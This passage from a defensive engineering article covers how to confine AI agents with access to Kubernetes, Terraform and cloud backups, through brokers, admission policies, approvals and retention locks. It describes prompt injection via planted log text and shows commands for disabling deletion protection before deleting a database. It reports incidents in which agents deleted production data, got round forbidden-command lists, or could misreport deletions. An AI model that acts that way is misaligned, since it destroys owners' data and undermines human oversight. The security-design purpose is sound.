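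OAuth token exchange can include Tom's identity in the request. OAuth is a standard for giving programs limited access on a person's behalf. When Tom makes his request, the chat system passes his login token to the gateway, which exchanges it for a narrower token that names both him and the agent. The central fields might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "tom@example.com",
  "act": {"sub": "incident-agent"},
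  "aud": "kubernetes-tools",
  "scope": "deployments:restart"
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the user whose authority the request uses, and `act` identifies the agent acting for that user. `aud` identifies the service that should accept the token, and `scope` limits what the token can be used for. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tool server permits only actions that both Tom and the agent are allowed to take. Tom isn't allowed to restart anything, so the server refuses the agent's restart request.

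The token only carries the names, so the tool server must check both for the protection to work. The gateway must also get Tom's identity from his login, never from the agent's text. Otherwise, an attacker could plant a log line to pass the request off as an administrator's.

### Kubernetes impersonation

Kubernetes can apply a user's permissions at the API server. The broker logs in with its own account and adds the header `Impersonate-User: tom@example.com`. The API server checks that the broker may impersonate Tom, replaces the broker's identity with his and applies his RBAC permissions. If Tom gets his permissions through a group, the broker has to name the group in another header and needs permission to impersonate the group too.

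In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, a user called clark isn't allowed to drain a node (move its pods elsewhere), but the command succeeds when he sets these headers by adding `--as=superman --as-group=system:masters`. A broker with the same freedom could give anyone full control of the cluster. Some less obvious identities are nearly as powerful. According to detection.fyi's *Kubernetes API Request Impersonating Privileged Identity*, a rule for finding attacks in audit logs, a caller who impersonates the cluster's controller manager can read every Secret and create service account tokens. Administrators should therefore use `resourceNames` to limit which users and groups a broker may impersonate.

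The broker should set the header, because an agent that sets it can choose any user on the list. Tailscale's *Configure Kubernetes RBAC for the API server proxy* describes a proxy that fills in the header from the caller's network identity. For an engineer's device, the proxy uses the engineer's login name, so an agent on the engineer's laptop would presumably get all the engineer's permissions.

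The newer, constrained form of impersonation needs two permissions. This pair lets a broker act as Jane, but only to change Deployments:

```yaml
# In a ClusterRole
- apiGroups: ["authentication.k8s.io"]
  resources: ["users"]
  resourceNames: ["jane@example.com"]
  verbs: ["impersonate:user-info"]
# In a Role for the namespace shop
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["impersonate-on:user-info:patch"]
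```

Jane must also have permission to change the Deployment herself. The broker doesn't need that permission under its own name.

Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025), the proposal for this feature, acknowledges that administrators can't pair particular users with particular actions. Let $F$ be the set of users the broker may impersonate and $M$ the set of actions it may take while impersonating them. An attacker who takes over the broker can then perform, through impersonation,

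$$M \cap \bigcup_{u \in F} P(u),$$

where $P(u)$ is what user $u$ may do. If an administrator wants the broker to list pods as Jane and create Secrets as Ravi, the rules also let it create Secrets as Jane, provided that Jane may do so. With the old `impersonate` permission, $M$ contains every action.

Constrained impersonation is probably still in beta, since it isn't in the list of newly stable features for version 1.37 that Kubernetes (2026) published on 26 August. Under the proposal, it would become stable in version 1.38, which Kubernetes has scheduled for 16 December. Administrators can use the audit log to find requests that still rely on the old permission, which works as a fallback until they remove it. The log adds an `impersonationConstraint` field only when the new rules allowed the impersonation, so a successful request with an impersonated user and no such field relied on the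 old permission.

The methods differ in whose permissions apply. In this comparison, Jane is an administrator. The agent's role allows restarts but not reading Secrets, and the constrained rules allow the same actions.

| Request | Agent's own login | Token exchange | Old impersonation | Constrained impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom asks for a restart | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
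| Jane asks for a restart | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Planted text in Jane's session asks for a Secret | Refused | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

If the planted text is a request for a restart instead, all four methods allow it, because both Jane and the agent may restart the service. These methods also need a person whose permissions they can apply. When an alert starts the agent at night, there is no such person, and only the agent's own narrow role limits what it can do.

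### Objections to brokers

A broker concentrates credentials, so an attacker who breaks into it may get them all. Anthropic counts keeping credentials in one secure place as an advantage over distributing them to every agent, which is fair if that place is more secure. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker stores the secrets in a file that any program with the engineer's permissions can read, including an agent outside the sandbox. A proxy that decrypts traffic also has access to all the data the agent sends and receives through it. Podala Narasimha reduces the concentration by giving each tool server its own service account with few permissions. Docker can limit a secret to one sandbox and store a command that fetches the secret instead of the secret itself.

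A broker can also fail. If it runs in the cluster that the agent is supposed to repair, an outage there may stop the broker too. Running it elsewhere helps, and engineers should keep a way to reach the cluster that doesn't depend on the broker. A failed broker leaves the agent with no access, which is safer than letting the agent bypass the broker and its controls. hoop.dev, which sells an access gateway, says that its masking, approval and recording depend on traffic passing through the gateway, so network rules have to block every other route.

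The most serious objection is that responses may contain secrets. An agent that requests a service account token from the API server through a proxy receives the token in the reply, even though it never saw the credential used for the request. In the notation for total reach, the broker keeps $c$ out of $C_0$, but the new token still enters $C_1$.

Docker's experimental custom secrets create another way for a secret to leak. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret anywhere in a request to an approved host, including the body. If that host accepts comments, the agent could post the placeholder as one, and the site would apparently store the real secret where the agent, and perhaps others, can read it.

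varlock's *Docker Sandboxes* describes a broker that searches responses and removes any secret it has added. This would catch the comment when the agent reads it back, unless the site had encoded the text differently, but not when a stranger reads it. Nor can the broker recognize a secret it has never held, such as a customer's password in a log. Podala Narasimha has log tools remove tokens and personal data before they return anything, which relies on recognizing them by their form. A tool with a fixed answer, like "restart requested", avoids the problem.

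### Disposable copies or live access?

Philogene would give agents no production access, even through a broker. He runs Qovery, which sells the environments he recommends. Each task gets its own running copy of the application in a separate cloud account, with invented or masked data, and the platform destroys the copy when the task ends. The copy uses real databases and queues from the cloud provider, because local imitations miss things like connection limits. The copy still needs credentials, but they give access only to things the owner can accept losing.

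Philogene rejects even read-only access to production. Customer data would enter the model's context, the agent's logs and any test files it writes, and a planted instruction could make the agent send that data to an attacker. He also warns against shared staging environments, which accumulate real keys and data over the months. The PocketOS incident supports this warning, since the agent was working on a staging task when it found the token it used to delete production data.

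A misconfigured copy can still put the live database at risk. Lemos's project had the live database's address in its test settings, and a copy made from those settings would have contained it too. Philogene's rules forbid production addresses in these environments, but a network rule that blocks the live database is more reliable.

The argument for live access is that agents need it to diagnose incidents. A fresh copy reproduces the application's code and configuration, but not a full disk on one node or the malformed order that keeps crashing the checkout page. Masking production data before copying it may even remove the detail that causes the crash. An agent restricted to copies can test a repair once someone knows the cause, but during an outage engineers mostly need help finding the cause.

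Podala Narasimha's design partly answers the objection to read access. One agent reads logs with read-only tools and has only the outgoing connections it needs. It passes a structured summary to a second agent, which can propose repairs but never sees the raw logs. This makes it much harder for an attacker to get data out, although text planted in the logs can still distort the summary.

The two positions mostly apply to different kinds of work. Grigorev could have rehearsed his migration in a disposable account, and most development tasks need nothing more. During incidents, letting an agent read production data through a broker and make a few named repairs seems a reasonable risk for a team whose logs contain little personal data. A hospital whose logs contain patient records has good reason to keep agents out of production, even if its engineers then take longer to find a fault.

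## What can stop a harmful change that the credentials allow?

If an administrator uses RBAC to let an agent scale `web`, RBAC can't stop the agent from scaling it to zero. RBAC checks a request's verb, resource, namespace and sometimes object name, but not its content, which includes the number of copies. A team can check the content automatically with a policy, have someone read a preview of the change, or hold the change until a person approves it.

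### Seven layers

Podala Narasimha gives all of these checks a place in a framework of seven technical layers, with governance across them.

| Layer | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Which account the agent uses | A service account for each agent |
| 2. Authorization and admission | Which requests the API server accepts | RBAC and admission policies |
| 3. Execution isolation | Where generated code runs | gVisor or Kata Containers |
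| 4. Network | Which addresses the agent can reach | Outgoing traffic only to named hosts |
| 5. Tool mediation | Which tool calls go ahead, and with what arguments | A gateway with a policy engine |
| 6. Data and secrets | What enters the agent's context | Logs with tokens removed |
| 7. Runtime detection | What programs do while they run | Stopping a sandboxed process that opens a token file |
| Governance | How much the agent may do alone | Approvals and limits on the number of changes |

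Layers 2 and 5 both check individual changes, and Podala Narasimha deliberately repeats some rules in both. The gateway has more information about a request, such as which user it came from. But an agent that bypasses the gateway with a stolen token is still subject to the API server's rules.

### An admission policy, clause by clause

The API server applies admission policies after RBAC allows a request and before it stores the change. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes the built-in kind, which became stable in version 1.30. Administrators write the rules as true-or-false expressions in the Common Expression Language (CEL), and the API server evaluates them itself, without an outside service. Admission policies don't apply to reads, so they can't stop an agent from reading a Secret.

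Podala Narasimha's example policy covers requests to create, update or delete Deployments and StatefulSets, which are similar to Deployments but meant for programs that keep data. It also covers their `scale` subresources, which `kubectl scale` uses to change the number of copies. A match condition limits the policy to callers whose names begin with `system:serviceaccount:agents:`, so it doesn't affect engineers' own requests.

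The API server accepts a selected request only if three rules are true. One rule keeps agents from changing anything in the `agents` namespace or in namespaces that start with `kube-`, where Kubernetes runs its own components. Another, `request.operation != 'DELETE'`, refuses every deletion, with a message that tells the agent to open a pull request instead. The remaining rule deals with scaling to zero:

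```
request.operation == 'DELETE' || !has(object.spec.replicas) || object.spec.replicas > 0
```

The symbol `||` means "or". A request satisfies this rule if it is a deletion, if it doesn't specify a number of copies, or if the number is above zero. The setting `failurePolicy: Fail` makes the API server refuse a request when it can't evaluate a rule. A separate object called a binding puts the policy into force, and here it makes the server refuse violations and record them in the audit log.

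The policy's match condition has a serious gap. It covers only usernames that begin with `system:serviceaccount:agents:`, but in Podala Narasimha's design, requests reach the API server from tool servers that run in another namespace under their own service accounts. If one of those servers sends a request to scale the checkout service to zero, the API server skips the policy. According to the design's list of components, policies should match the identities of both agents and tools, but the printed policy matches only agents. The design relies on this policy to reject the planted request about the checkout service if the gateway fails. The API server also skips the policy when a broker uses impersonation, because it replaces the broker's name with the user's.

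The policy also covers only two kinds of object, so an agent could still delete the Service that directs visitors to the shop's pods if RBAC permits it. Kubernetes' *KEP-2021* proposes letting the autoscaler, which adjusts the number of copies to the load, go down to zero for some measurements. An agent that can edit the autoscaler's settings could then make it reduce the shop to zero copies, and the request would come from the autoscaler's own account.

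Policy authors often forget the `scale` subresource. Red Hat's *CAPI / MAPI MachineSet VAPs don't cover the scale subresource* reports that two policies in OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, covered MachineSet objects but not their `scale` subresource, so users could bypass the policies with `kubectl scale`. A controller reverses the change, but the cluster might create or delete machines first. Policies for two other engines, Kyverno and OPA Gatekeeper, can have the same gap. Kyverno's *Restrict Scale* is a sample policy written to cover both the object and its `scale` subresource, and Red Hat's *OPA Gatekeeper is not enforcing deployment replicas using oc or kubectl scale* describes a limit on copies that Gatekeeper did not enforce when users ran `kubectl scale`.

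Podala Narasimha's policy includes the scale subresource, but the rule against zero may not work there. A request to the subresource contains a Scale object, and Kubernetes' *scale v1 autoscaling* lists its `replicas` field as an integer. Software often omits such a field when its value is zero. If the API server does that here, the rule's `has` check is false and the request passes. A team should test this on its cluster before relying on the rule.

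The rule also lets an agent reduce a service from 40 copies to one, which on a busy day is about as bad as zero. CEL can compare the new object with the old one, so an administrator could refuse any change that removes more than half of the copies. But the agent could still get from 40 to one in six permitted steps. A fixed minimum is harder to get around. This version of the two clauses also covers tool servers, assuming they run in a namespace called `agent-tools`:

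```yaml
matchConditions:
- name: agent-or-tool-server
  expression: >-
    request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:') ||
    request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agent-tools:')
validations:
- expression: "request.operation == 'DELETE' || object.spec.replicas >= 2"
  message: "agents must leave at least two copies running"
```

Without the `has` clause, a missing number should cause an error, and `failurePolicy: Fail` refuses the change when that happens. Programs that normally run as a single copy would need an exception.

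An engineer can test the policy safely with a server-side dry run, in which the API server checks a request as usual but discards the change:

```
kubectl scale deployment web --replicas=0 --namespace=shop \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:agent-tools:kubernetes --dry-run=server
```

The command should fail with the policy's message. If RBAC refuses the request first, the request hasn't reached the policy. The same command with `--replicas=3` should succeed, which shows that the policy doesn't refuse everything. RBAC must also keep agents from editing the policy or its binding, because Kubernetes exempts both from admission policies of this kind.

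### The gateway's policy and the autonomy tiers

At the gateway, a policy engine called Open Policy Agent receives the agent's name, the tool and the arguments, and decides whether the call may go ahead. Podala Narasimha's example lets the agent read within its own namespaces and open pull requests in approved repositories. It always refuses to scale anything to zero. For other decisions, the paper sets out how much autonomy an agent should have in each environment:

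| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Notify someone | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

The example policies don't implement this table. The gateway's rule for disruptive calls, such as restarts, allows them after approval, but it covers only namespaces whose names begin with `prod-`. No rule allows these calls in development, and the policy refuses any call that no rule allows. The agent therefore can't restart a development service at all, although the table would let it do so without approval. The admission policy refuses all deletions, although the table allows them after approval in development and staging.

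Both mistakes make the policies stricter than intended, so they aren't dangerous in themselves, but a hurried fix could be. An engineer who notices that restarts fail in development might add a rule that allows them in every namespace whose name doesn't begin with `prod-`. That would also allow restarts without approval in `shop`, the production namespace on the invented laptop. The rule should list the development namespaces instead, so that a restart in a namespace with an unexpected name is refused.

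Administrators therefore need to test these policies like any other code, with at least one request for every cell of the table. Podala Narasimha says that inconsistency between policies remains a risk. He also proposes switching off the upper layers one at a time to confirm that the lower ones still prevent the harm. Nobody has run that experiment on his design, and the paper reports no measured results.

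Rules about single changes also miss harmful repetition. In one of the paper's examples, an agent keeps restarting a program whose errors come from a failing database, and each restart makes the outage worse. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm, since they need no attacker. His design limits how many changes an agent can make to one object in a given time. After repeated failures, it stops the agent and hands the incident to a person. These measures work well against repetition but don't prevent a single bad change.

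### Reading a Terraform plan

Few published systems let an agent change anything. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, examined 22 operations systems built on language models. They classed 14 as assistants that only advise, six as investigators that only read, and two as able to make changes. Neither of those two had been through a controlled comparison in production. For an agent that carries out changes under supervision, they require checks beforehand, a preview, a person's approval and a way to undo the change.

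Terraform has a preview built in. Suppose a security scan reports that the shop's production database is unencrypted, and an agent changes one line of the configuration to turn encryption on. It then runs `terraform plan -out=change.tfplan`, which saves the proposed changes to a file and prints something like this:

```
  # aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
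      ~ endpoint          = "SHOP_ADDRESS" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (48 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

  # aws_security_group.shop will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_security_group" "shop" {
      ~ tags = {
          + "reviewed" = "true"
        }
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A reviewer who looks for the encryption setting will find `false -> true`, as expected. But AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform would delete it and create an empty one. The plan marks the replacement with the symbol `-/+`, the note "forces replacement" and the last two words of the summary. A tired reviewer could miss all three in a plan with 60 changes. The hidden attributes include the deletion protection setting, which could determine whether the deletion succeeds.

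A program doesn't get tired of reading plans. This command prints every resource that a saved plan would delete, including those it would replace:

```
terraform show -json change.tfplan | jq -r \
  '.resource_changes[] | select(.change.actions | index("delete")) | .address'
```

Here it prints `aws_db_instance.shop`. A pipeline can stop whenever the list contains a database, and ask for a separate approval that names it.

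Reviewers should approve the saved Terraform plan file. If the agent later runs `terraform apply` without it, Terraform computes a new plan, which may differ from the one they read. With the file, Terraform makes only the changes in it and doesn't ask for confirmation. The pipeline should store the file where the agent can't replace it and keep it private, since it may contain passwords in plain text.

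### When the state file is wrong

A Terraform plan is only as reliable as the state file it uses. Terraform looks up the resources listed in that file and compares them with the configuration. If the file is missing, as Grigorev's was at first, the plan contains no deletions that would alert a reviewer. If the file belongs to another environment, the plan describes changes to that environment, in the same format and possibly with the same names.

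In the DataTalks.Club accident, Terraform had built the duplicates from the same configuration as the production resources, so a plan to destroy either set would have listed many of the same names. Only the identifiers that AWS assigns to each resource would have reliably distinguished the two plans, and few people memorize those. The agent was no better able to tell the plans apart, because it relied on the same state file. A reviewer needs a source that doesn't depend on that file, such as the cloud account's list of resources.

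A saved plan gives some protection here because it records which state file it came from. Terraform gives every new state an identifier, called its lineage, and will not apply a plan to a state with a different lineage. If, before the agent swapped the files, Grigorev had saved and reviewed a plan to delete the duplicates, Terraform would have rejected it afterwards. But a plan made after the swap would have run. Teams can prevent the swap itself by keeping state in remote storage and letting only the pipeline choose which state to use.

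### Dry runs and pull requests

The nearest Kubernetes equivalent to a plan is the server-side dry run. `kubectl diff` uses one to show how an object would change, including any defaults the server would add. A dry run requires the same permissions as the real change, so an agent with a read-only Role can't run one. A tool server with its own login can run the dry run and return the result.

A dry run doesn't show the consequences of a change. The command `kubectl delete namespace shop --dry-run=server` prints a single line:

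```
namespace "shop" deleted (server dry run)
```

The real command would also delete every Deployment, Secret and storage claim in the namespace.

With GitOps, the agent doesn't need permission to change the cluster. It edits the configuration in a repository and opens a pull request. A person reviews and merges it, and a controller such as Argo CD or Flux applies the merged version. Podala Narasimha recommends that for every tool that can make a change directly, the agent also have a way to propose the change, so that most repairs go through a pull request. The team then has a record of who merged the change and an earlier version to return to.

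A pull request shows which lines changed in the repository, and those changes can look less serious than their effect on the live cluster. If the controller deletes objects that are no longer in the repository, removing a file deletes the live object it defines. A one-line edit to a shared template can change 40 services. The pipeline should therefore generate the final configuration, compare it with the live cluster, and add the differences to the pull request.

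The arrangement also depends on who can merge pull requests. The controller often has permission to change the whole cluster, and it applies whatever reaches the main branch. An agent that can merge its own pull requests can therefore change anything the controller can, even without a Kubernetes login. The same is true if the repository automatically merges any pull request that passes its tests, since the agent can write the change and may be able to rewrite the tests. An auditor should count a pipeline that merges and applies changes automatically as a powerful credential.

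Branch protection can require approval from someone other than the author. The agent's account must not be able to approve pull requests or change that rule, and changes to the files that define the pipeline also need human review. Even planning can be dangerous, because a Terraform configuration can run other programs during the plan. If a pipeline uses production credentials to plan every new pull request, anyone who can open a pull request may be able to use those credentials before a reviewer has seen the change. Planning with read-only credentials that can't access stored secrets makes this much less harmful.

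### What an approval covers

In Podala Narasimha's design, an engineer who receives an approval request sees who asked for the change, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and the result of a dry run. The gateway ties the approval to a hash of the tool's name and arguments. If the engineer approves a restart of `web` and the agent then tries to scale it, the hash differs and the gateway blocks the call. The approval also expires, so an agent can't scale a service down on Monday morning using an approval from a quiet Sunday night.

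The hash protects only what it includes. If the argument is a file name, the agent can get approval and then change the file's contents. The command `terraform apply` is even less informative, since the changes depend on the configuration and the state when it runs. The approval should therefore cover the contents of a file and, for Terraform, the saved plan.

### How often people notice a bad command

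An approval helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the rate was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe.

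An experiment in the August post is better evidence. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

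Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers weren't working on their own systems and had nothing to lose, so an engineer reviewing a command for a real production database would probably do better. But these limitations don't explain the decline during a session as easily, and engineers who use agents all day see many prompts.

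In these results, a routine prompt also added little to the classifier. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring both approvals for each command would still have let 110 through, lowering the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

In the March tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had really gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had authorized. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't authorize overwriting the repository's history. Both posts advise people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

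People seem to pay more attention when they see a whole plan. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They may have rejected many of those plans as poor work rather than as dangerous, but at least they were reading them. In production, it therefore seems better to ask an engineer to approve two complete changes a day than 60 separate commands. Policies can handle routine requests, and the engineer can spend a few minutes reviewing a plan that deletes something.

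### What infrastructure engineers want

*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a July 2025 survey of Microsoft developers, including written answers from 101 people who work on infrastructure and operations. These respondents wanted AI to take over repetitive work but wanted a person to control any write access to production. One wrote that "AI is not a system administrator" and would let it only read and send alerts.

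About 41% of respondents wanted help gathering evidence during an incident, and about 34% wanted help with pipelines and infrastructure configuration. In both cases, they wanted the AI to change production only if a person had agreed to the change. Respondents who wanted help with maintenance asked for recommendations with evidence they could check, because they feared that people would start approving changes without reviewing them, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that this fear was justified.

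Choudhuri and colleagues call the limit on production writes non-negotiable, but they don't say what share of the 101 mentioned it. Only about 15% of the invited developers responded, all of them from one company. Agents have also improved a great deal since July 2025, but the developers drew similar limits even around tasks they thought AI could handle, because they would still be accountable for the result. Better models may therefore not change their minds.

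### Forbidden command strings

People who tire of prompts often write rules that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule by hand. It also reports that 5% had allowed any shell command and another 43% had allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is hardly narrower than allowing any shell command, because a Python script can start any other program.

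Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness. If a harness blocks any command that contains `kubectl delete`, the agent can still build the command from two variables, run it from a script with a harmless name, or send the request to the API server with `curl`. If the harness also blocks `terraform destroy`, the agent can still destroy resources by running `terraform apply -destroy`, or by removing them from the configuration and applying the result. An agent can find these routes without bad intentions, because when one command fails it tries another, as agents do with any error. The list also blocks harmless commands, such as a search for the words "kubectl delete" in the documentation.

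In its March post, Anthropic concedes that any list of risky patterns "will inevitably be incomplete". Its classifier instead tries to work out what a command, including any script the agent has written, would do. This catches more than text matching, but the classifier still has to predict what a program will do before it runs.

The Kubernetes API server receives a deletion as a request from a particular caller to delete a particular object, whether the agent used kubectl, `curl` or a Python script. An admission policy can therefore refuse the deletion without predicting what a command will do, and it covers commands its author didn't anticipate. Other services also enforce their own permissions on the requests they receive, but some don't let customers add rules about a request's content. For those services, a gateway that holds the credential can apply the rules instead.

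With named operations, like the restart tool described earlier, the model doesn't write any command text. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses named operations to respond to intrusions. The model chooses from six types of action, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and ordinary code checks the arguments and builds the command from a template. The model can still choose the wrong action or target. Checking that an address is correctly written won't reveal that it belongs to the company's own payment server, so the system also needs a list of protected addresses.

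String lists are still worth having as a warning because they take a minute to set up and will stop an agent that simply types `terraform destroy`, as Grigorev's agent did.

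## How can losses be limited and reversed?

No check catches every harmful change an agent makes, so an owner should expect one to get through eventually. How much the owner then loses depends largely on what the agent could not delete.

### Can the agent delete the backup?

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's total reach doesn't include deleting it. In the earlier notation, a backup $b$ passes this test if

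$$\mathrm{delete}(b) \notin A_N.$$

Deleting a backup includes indirect methods, such as destroying its encryption key. If one role can delete all 30 nightly snapshots, they protect against that role no better than a single snapshot would.

Deleting an AWS database also deletes its automated backups in the same region unless the caller chooses to retain them, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. Manual snapshots remain. The command that deleted `shop-prod` in the sandbox example skipped the final snapshot and didn't ask to keep the automated backups, so it would have deleted them too. AWS says its support staff may be able to recover a deleted database for up to six days, but it doesn't promise this.

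Backups that outlive the database can still be deleted. One command removes retained automated backups, according to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*, and another deletes manual snapshots. A role that can change the database's settings can also set the backup retention period to zero. Elastic's *AWS RDS Snapshot Deleted* (2024), a rule for detecting attacks in AWS logs, treats that change much like deleting a snapshot because it prevents future restore points.

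On Railway, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. If someone deletes the volume or the whole project, only database dumps (exported copies) stored elsewhere survive, according to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*. The guide describes a nightly job that uploads a dump to a storage bucket, but its instructions put the bucket in the same project and the bucket's keys in the job's variables. An agent with a token for the whole account, like the one at PocketOS, could presumably delete the bucket or read the keys. The guide also allows a bucket outside Railway, which is safer if the job's keys can add files but not delete them.

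### Separate accounts and retention locks

Backups in a separate cloud account are protected from the agent if none of the roles it can obtain give access to that account. Ideally, the backup account fetches the copies itself, so that production needs no permissions there. The auditor should also check the deployment system's role, which may have access to every account in the organization.

A retention lock can protect a backup even from a powerful role. AWS Backup offers two kinds. In governance mode, users with sufficient permissions can remove the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can remove it after a grace period of at least three days, and neither the account's root user nor AWS itself can delete a backup before its retention period ends. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes the same two modes for files in S3, where a caller with one special permission can bypass governance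 mode. Only compliance mode protects backups and files from an agent that might obtain administrator rights.

When an agent makes an ordinary request to delete a locked file, S3 reports success but only adds a marker that hides the file. The locked version is still there and can be recovered. The agent may therefore mistakenly report that it has deleted a backup, and an engineer who believes the report may not try to recover the file.

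In compliance mode, nobody can delete a backup that was locked by mistake, so the owner pays to store it until it expires. The lock also doesn't protect backups if someone closes the account, because AWS deletes the vault's contents 90 days later. Nor does it stop an agent from switching off the backup job. If each backup is kept for 30 days, none will be left a month after the last one, so a missing nightly backup should set off an alert.

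### Restore drills

A backup that nobody has restored may turn out to be incomplete or unreadable. In Railway's drill, an engineer loads a dump into a scratch database, compares the number of rows in each table with production, and looks at some recent entries. The engineer then records how long the restore took, known as the recovery time, and how old the dump was, known as the recovery point. With recovery time $T$ and recovery point $P$ in hours, the damage from a deletion is roughly

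$$d = c_T T + c_P P,$$

where $c_T$ is the cost of an hour's outage and $c_P$ the cost of losing an hour's changes. If these are 1,000 and 500 euros, a two-hour restore from a dump that is 24 hours old costs 14,000 euros, of which 12,000 is for lost changes. A faster restore would barely help this owner, but more frequent backups would.

Point-in-time recovery, which replays a continuous log of changes, can limit the loss to minutes' worth of changes. Railway's version covers about four weeks and restores into a new database, leaving the old one running. But it doesn't survive deletion of the project, so the owner also needs a database dump stored elsewhere.

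Grigorev automated his restore drill after losing the course platform. Every night, a program restores the latest automated backup into a new database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It then stops the new database to save money and deletes the previous day's copy. This confirms that the backup loads, but counting rows in one table doesn't check whether the data is correct. If an agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for a day, the newest copy will contain the same errors. Grigorev also keeps separate backups in S3, with earlier versions of each file.

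### Deletion protection

Grigorev turned on two forms of deletion protection, one in Terraform and one in AWS. For the invented shop, they look like this:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
  # engine, size and other settings
  deletion_protection = true

  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}
```

With `prevent_destroy`, Terraform rejects any plan that would delete the database. The setting has no effect on the AWS command-line tool, and if someone removes the whole block from the configuration, the setting is removed too and Terraform will delete the database. The `deletion_protection` line makes AWS refuse deletion requests from any program. AWS turns this on by default for databases created in its web console, but Terraform users have to turn it on themselves.

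An agent whose role can change database settings needs only one extra command:

```
aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-prod \
  --no-deletion-protection --apply-immediately
aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-prod \
  --skip-final-snapshot
```

Disabling a database's deletion protection causes no outage, so nobody is likely to notice it. AWS even suggests in its error message for a protected database that the user disable the protection and retry, and an agent trying to finish its task may well do so. Grigorev acknowledges that someone can remove both protections from the command line, but values them for the extra steps they add.

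That extra step might not have saved him. If his Terraform configuration had included deletion protection from the start, any duplicate databases it created would have been protected too. The agent would have had to switch off the protection to delete the duplicates as he asked, and after the state file changed, it might have done the same to the production database. To keep the agent from switching off the protection, an administrator has to withhold `rds:ModifyDBInstance` from it. That permission also covers ordinary changes such as resizing, which the agent could request through a broker instead.

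### Delayed deletion

Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through its API, as its dashboard already had. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delays deletion of the volume's backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, confirms the change for volumes. At least one earlier customer had needed the delay too. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume lost on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

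Abdelwahab writes that "all deletes" now have the delay, but this doesn't seem to include wiping a volume. In *Production Data Loss*, a post on Railway's support forum, the customer muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a database volume on 7 May. According to the reply, the 48-hour grace period applied if the customer had deleted the old volume, but not if they had wiped it. An agent that wiped a volume instead of deleting it would also bypass the delay.

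Delaying permanent deletion helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. With a 48-hour delay, a little-used volume that an agent deletes at 6 p.m. on a Friday is permanently lost at 6 p.m. on Sunday. Railway emails a restoration link, which helps only if someone reads the email before then. Replit (2025), another hosting platform, keeps deleted databases for seven days, which covers a weekend. The agent must also be unable to end the delay early. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash that users can empty immediately, so an agent with permission to empty it could bypass the delay.

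### Which actions can be undone?

| Action | How to undo it | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a pod | Kubernetes starts a replacement automatically | Requests in progress and data held only in memory |
| Changing a network rule | Put the old rule back | Requests that failed, or data that left, in the meantime |
| Deleting data | Restore a backup | Changes made since the backup |
| Disclosing a secret | Replace the secret | Anything a stranger read or did with it |

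Changes to network rules are the hardest to classify as reversible or irreversible. If an agent blocks the checkout page for ten minutes, restoring the rule ends the harm. But if it opens a database to the internet for that long, someone may have copied the data, and they will still have it after the rule is restored.

Backups can't undo disclosure, because restoring the owner's data doesn't remove the copies other people hold. The owner can replace a leaked password to prevent further use of it, but can't replace a customer's medical history. Disclosure can also go unnoticed because a database keeps working after it is copied, whereas a deletion usually causes an outage. Retention locks don't prevent disclosure. AWS notes that users can still share some disk snapshots from a locked vault with other accounts unless an administrator separately denies that permission.

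Read access can do more lasting harm than write access, though it is usually ranked as safer. A company with tested backups may suffer only a short disruption if an agent deletes its customer database, but nobody can reverse the harm if the agent leaks it. This is the main reason to use sandboxes and brokers that keep secrets and customer data away from the agent.

### Caps, staged changes and circuit breakers

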